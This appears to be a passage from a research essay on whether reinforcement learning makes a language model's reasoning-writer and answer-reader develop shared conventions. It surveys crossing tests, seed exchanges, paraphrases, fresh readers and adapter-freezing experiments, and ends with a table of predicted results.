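An interaction of this size doesn't prove co-evolution, because the two sides may have improved separately at a task that needs both. Suppose an answer is right only if the writer records a result correctly and the reader then uses it correctly, and training independently raises each success rate from 50% to 90%. The base pair succeeds 25% of the time, a pair with one trained side succeeds 45% of the time, and the fully trained pair succeeds 81% of the time. The interaction is 16 points, or 0.75 in log-odds, which is larger than in the first example by both measures, although neither side adapted to the other. If success in the first example also requires both steps to succeed, separate gains would produce a success rate of 0.50 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 67%, leaving only 8 points to explain.

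Unfamiliar text could explain the whole 15-point interaction. The base reader isn't used to the trained model's style, and the trained reader may no longer be used to the base model's. The effect would be large enough if it lowered each mixed pair's score by 7.5 points.

Foreign text can substantially lower a model's accuracy. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted 15 models with a passage of reasoning about a different question. Average accuracy fell to 74.9% on mathematics problems that every model had always solved. Stronger models did not recover more often. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best mathematics benchmark scores, recovered 33% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98% of the time. Off-topic text is a harsher test than an unfamiliar style, so the drop in accuracy should be smaller in a crossing test. Li and Goyal also found that reinforcement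 learning improved recovery after supervised training had stopped helping. A reader trained this way may therefore handle foreign text better in general, without having learned any convention from its own writer.

### Reasoning passed between models

Most published crossing tests use different models rather than checkpoints of one model. They show that reasoning text is usually still useful to models that didn't write it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning of three stronger models to four weaker ones. On AIME problems, the weaker models scored 16% to 46% with their own reasoning, and the stronger models scored 70% to 84%. When given a stronger model's complete reasoning, the weaker models came within 0.17 points of that model's accuracy on average. The gap was 0.46 points on a test of specialist knowledge and 3.63 points on logic puzzles.

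Much of this success came from copying. Cheng and colleagues split the reasoning into ten parts and revealed them one at a time. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct AIME answers came only after the text stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before the text stated it. The useful text before that point supplied a general approach about as often as concrete progress in the calculation. A crossing test should therefore cut the text off before it states the answer, or nearly every reader will look equally good.

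*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the first 20% of a stronger model's reasoning could let a weaker model solve problems it had failed. Transfer worked better within a model family, but Qwen3-0.6B also benefited from the very different reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B.

Li and Goyal report much less benefit than Bachmann and colleagues. They gave each model the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning on problems it had solved at most once in eight attempts. No model solved more than 9.2% of a shared set of mathematics problems, although some solved up to 35% of the problems selected for them individually. The shared set contained only problems that all the tested models found hard, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

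If particular writers and readers shared special conventions, the best writer should depend on the reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this indirectly in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, using 84,396 pieces of reasoning written by 12 models. They gave weaker models progressively longer openings of this reasoning to read, and ranked the writers by the readers' accuracy. The rankings from two readers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, correlated at 0.90. Rankings from a wider set of readers, including some from the writers' own families, also agreed well with Phi-3-Mini's (0.74 to 0.93). So most of what made one writer's reasoning more helpful than another's applied to readers in general. But rankings are too coarse to rule out a small advantage for matched writers and readers.

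More accurate models tended to write text that was less useful to weaker readers. Across models, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.39, and GPT-OSS-120B ranked first for accuracy but eleventh for usefulness. This doesn't establish that the models use private codes, because a strong model can also leave out steps that it doesn't need but a weaker reader does.

*CoT-X* (2025) comes closer to a full crossing test. It paired eight models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families in all 64 combinations on Japanese medical exam questions. Pairs from the same family worked best. DeepSeek reasoning also helped Qwen models more than Qwen reasoning helped DeepSeek models, but this asymmetry is hard to interpret because the Qwen models were already much better at the exam. The advantage within families shows that a shared background helps, but reinforcement learning may not be the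 cause, since models in a family also share training data and style.

One result from Li and Goyal is evidence against a special match between a model and its teacher. Some of their models had learned to reason from a particular teacher's text, but they gained no more from that teacher's guidance than from another strong model's.

Two studies compare text from before and after reinforcement learning. The first, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), guided the base model with opening tokens from a model that had a simplified version of the trained weight changes. The base model's reasoning moved towards that of the trained model, which the paper attributes to patterns the base model already had. This is the cell with trained text and a base reader. The result favours reuse of existing patterns, but it doesn't show how much better a trained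 reader would do with the same text.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ordinary reward for correct answers. They cut off each checkpoint's reasoning after 70% of its tokens and had a fixed 3-billion-parameter model finish it. Late in training, the fixed model's accuracy fell clearly while the trained model's own accuracy stayed stable.

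We would expect that pattern if the trained model's writer and reader were growing more specific to each other. But the trained model's majority vote over 64 attempts also became less accurate at about the same time, which suggests that its reasoning had become less dependable even when the model itself continues from it. The trained model may also have started skipping steps that a smaller model can't fill in. To separate these explanations, we would need to give the same text to earlier and later checkpoints from the same run, and to an outside model of equal size.

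### Exchange between training runs

Exchanging text between runs that differ only in their random seed avoids the main problems with crossing early and late checkpoints. Both runs have had the same amount of training, so their writers and readers should be about equally skilled. Run A's reader should do nearly as well with run B's text as with run A's if the two sides merely improved separately, but less well if each run developed its own way of encoding information.

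In the bit example, if one run settled on the copying code and another on the reversed code, both would fail every time after an exchange. If each code is equally likely, half of all pairs of runs will use the same code by chance, so the researcher needs more than two runs.

A drop in performance after the exchange would be good evidence of a run-specific convention, but unchanged performance would not rule out co-evolution. If pretraining gives both sides a slight tendency to copy the bit, nearly every run will strengthen copying, and the exchange will work even though each side's learning depended on the other. The test is therefore most sensitive when pretraining leaves the meaning of a token undecided. Researchers do not seem to have tried it yet with reinforcement-learning runs of a language model that differ only in seed.

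### Paraphrases and fresh readers

A researcher can also have an unrelated model paraphrase both the base text and the trained text, then repeat the crossing test. If the 15-point interaction disappears, the match depended on wording. If it remains, the match depended on something the paraphrase preserved, such as which intermediate results the text includes. Co-evolution could produce either outcome. For example, a writer might learn to record a particular subtotal while the reader learns to use it, and a good paraphrase would keep that subtotal.

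*CoT-X* offers some evidence about the effect of wording. A separate model rewrote the reasoning as a short summary, and model pairs from different families were among those that gained most. But because the comparison was with text cut off at the same length, the summary may have helped by keeping the important evidence rather than by removing an unfamiliar style.

To test whether the original partner is necessary, a researcher can freeze the trained model's text and train a fresh reader, a new copy of the base model, to answer from it, as Capone did with invented symbols. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) used an early version of this method for language models. It trained separate GPT-2 models to predict the correct answer from the partial reasoning of five other models, to measure how much information each step added.

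The fresh reader's speed of learning matters as evidence of co-evolution, as well as its final score. If it does well before any training, the text is in a language the base model already knows. If it starts badly and improves, it may be learning a convention or just getting better at the task. Training a second fresh reader for equally long on the base model's text would measure the general improvement. Training a third on text shuffled between problems would show how well a reader can do without using the content.

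Even a clear success shows only that a reader can learn from the finished text. An earlier reader may still have shaped that text during training.

### The order of the changes

Training checkpoints can show whether the circuit that writes a useful token or the circuit that reads it changed first. At each checkpoint, the researcher measures how often the model writes the token and how much changing it alters the answer. If changing the token already has a large effect at the start and only the frequency of writing rises, training has mainly taught the model to write a token it could already use. If a small increase in the token's effect is followed by a faster rise in how often the model writes it, and a small increase in writing is also followed by a faster rise in the token's effect, the pattern fits co-evolution.

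*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* provides a rough version of these measurements. Its chess models write out candidate moves before choosing one, so a program can check the candidates and the choice separately. During reinforcement learning, the models became more likely to include the correct move in their reasoning and more likely to choose the best move they had considered. These improvements needn't depend on each other, because better chess judgement could produce both.

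Testing each reader checkpoint on text from every checkpoint gives further evidence. If readers simply improve with training, the latest one should do best with text from every checkpoint. If the writer and reader circuits keep changing their convention, each reader should do best with text from about the same point in training, and later readers may even get worse at using early text. Unfamiliar style could cause the same pattern, so the pattern can suggest that the circuits depend on each other but can't establish it.

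### Training with one side frozen

The strictest claim is that each circuit's change depended on the other's, and only an experiment that controls one circuit during training tests this directly. But the two circuits share weights, so freezing the one that reads the generated tokens would normally also freeze much of the one that writes them.

Adapters solve this problem. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. At rank 16, the adapter for a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has 65,536 numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in W.

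Suppose the model uses one adapter, φ, while it writes its reasoning c, and another, ψ, while it gives its answer a to the prompt x. The policy gradient then divides into two parts:

∇_φ J = E[ R ∇_φ log π_φ(c | x) ]

∇_ψ J = E[ R ∇_ψ log π_ψ(a | x, c) ].

To freeze the reader, the researcher skips the second update. The reader still influences the reward, but the writer's updates can no longer change the reader. The reader also has to reprocess the reasoning tokens with its own adapter. Otherwise it would use the writer's cached activations, and information could pass between the two through those activations as well as through the tokens.

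Separate adapters for reasoning and answering already work in practice. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) loaded one adapter for the reasoning and switched to another for the answer, so that models would follow instructions in both. With the reasoning adapter alone, Qwen3-8B followed 76% of instructions when a benchmark applied them to its reasoning, but only 47% when it applied them to the answer. Switching adapters kept the first figure at 76% and raised the second to 86%. The training was supervised, so these results don't show how reinforcement learning would change the two adapters.

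Dividing the model at the end of its reasoning is too coarse for some circuits. In long addition, for example, the model writes and uses a carry within the same passage. The researcher could turn on the writer's adapter only when the model predicts the token after "carry", and use the reader's adapter for the following digit. The writer and reader would each keep a separate cache of the text. The researcher would still need tracing methods to identify which components on each side write or read the carry.

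The closest existing experiment is in *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It trained an adapter on Qwen3-1.7B and paired the adapted model with a frozen copy of the original. The frozen copy wrote up to 128 tokens, then the two models took turns adding up to 256 tokens each to the same reasoning. The frozen copy always gave the final answer. Training applied the reward for a correct answer only to the adapted model's reasoning tokens.

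The table shows the percentage of correct answers when different writers shared the reasoning with a frozen model.

| Frozen model that answers | Writer that joins it | Mathematics | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | none | 81.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | trained alone | 88.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | trained beside a frozen copy | 89.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 96.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | untrained | 93.0 | 79.7 |
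| Qwen3-4B | trained alone | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | trained beside a frozen copy | 96.1 | 82.8 |

The model trained alone scored 89.8% in mathematics when it did both the reasoning and the answering, and 88.2% when the original 1.7-billion-parameter model gave the answers instead. Most of its 8.5-point gain therefore didn't require a trained model to give the answer. The writer trained beside a frozen copy also scored 89.8%, which suggests the improvement didn't need both sides to change. This favours reuse, as does the earlier finding by Akgül and colleagues that training on a fixed set of rollouts worked about as well as full reinforcement learning.

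The evidence is still thin. Liang and colleagues ran each kind of training once and tested 128 questions per subject, so the difference between 88.2% and 89.8% is two questions. They also used those questions to choose the checkpoint, and another table in the paper gives that checkpoint 93.0% in mathematics. More importantly, although the experiment froze the partner, the trained model read the shared reasoning whenever it took a turn, so its own reading circuits could change too.

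The results with Qwen3-4B are mixed. The writer trained alone was the least helpful partner in mathematics, which could mean that its text had become specific to its own reader. But it was only four questions behind the untrained writer, and its training had not included taking turns.

In larger experiments on visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, a writer trained beside one frozen model also raised the accuracy of models from other families. The gain was 11.5 points for Kimi K2.6, and 5.2 or 17.7 points for Nemotron 3 Ultra, depending on its thinking mode. Models with different token vocabularies could use the writer's text, so it was not a code private to the pair trained together. Liang and colleagues did not compare these gains with those from an untrained writer. Their procedure also prompted the paired models for an answer, while models working alone had to reach one by themselves.

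When training a writer model, Lee and colleagues cut its reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and gave extra reward if a frozen reader could finish it correctly. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen reader, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 reached 77.0%, compared with 76.2% under ordinary reward, and majority-vote accuracy over 64 attempts rose from 82.2% to 84.2%. With a Llama reader of similar size, single-attempt accuracy was 74.0%. The choice of reader may therefore have changed how the writer developed, which is half of the strictest claim. To confirm this, researchers would need to repeat the training and check whether each writer suits its own reader better than it suits the other readers.

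A fuller experiment would start many runs from the same checkpoint, training both adapters in some runs and freezing either the reader or the writer in others. It would then compare the writers' next-token predictions after identical passages, because their accuracy would also depend on their readers. Differences between the conditions would have to exceed the usual differences between seeds.

Freezing the reader might only slow the writer's learning, since a weak reader earns less reward. The evidence would be much stronger if readers frozen in different states led writers to adopt different conventions, as in the bit example. The researcher could also combine a writer and a reader that had each trained with a frozen partner. In the invented crossing example, a combined accuracy of 75% would mean that separate improvement was enough. If the pair reached only 60%, and unfamiliar text did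 little harm in an exchange between seeds, the missing 15 points would probably come from training the two sides together.

### Predicted results

The predictions below assume that the text stops before the answer and that the researcher has measured how much unfamiliar wording ordinarily lowers performance. "Functionless tokens" means that the model writes tokens its later steps do not use.

| Test | Co-evolution | Reuse | Separate improvement | Functionless tokens |
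|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross early and late checkpoints | the matched pair does better than separate gains predict | the base reader gets most of the benefit from trained text | both sides help, and an interaction appears if the task needs both | accuracy depends on the reader, whichever tokens it sees |
| Exchange text between seeds | a large loss if the runs settled on different conventions | little loss | little loss | little loss |
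| Paraphrase the text | a loss if the convention lies in the wording | little loss | little loss | little loss |
| Train a fresh reader on frozen text | it starts badly and improves more than on base text | it does well from the start | it improves about equally on base text | it does as well with shuffled text |
| Track the order of changes | each side's progress follows changes in the other | the model writes the token more often, with little change in how it uses it | both sides improve, without consistent timing | the token becomes more common, but changing it never affects the answer |
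| Freeze the reader | the writer learns a different convention or makes much less progress | the writer gains almost as much as usual | the writer makes its usual progress | the writer's choice of these tokens has no effect on reward |
| Freeze the writer | the reader learns a different convention or makes much less progress | the reader changes little, and most of the gain disappears | the reader makes its usual progress | the reader gains as much as usual |
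| Combine halves trained separately | they fall short of a pair trained together | they do as well as a pair trained together | they do as well as a pair trained together | the choice of writer makes no difference |
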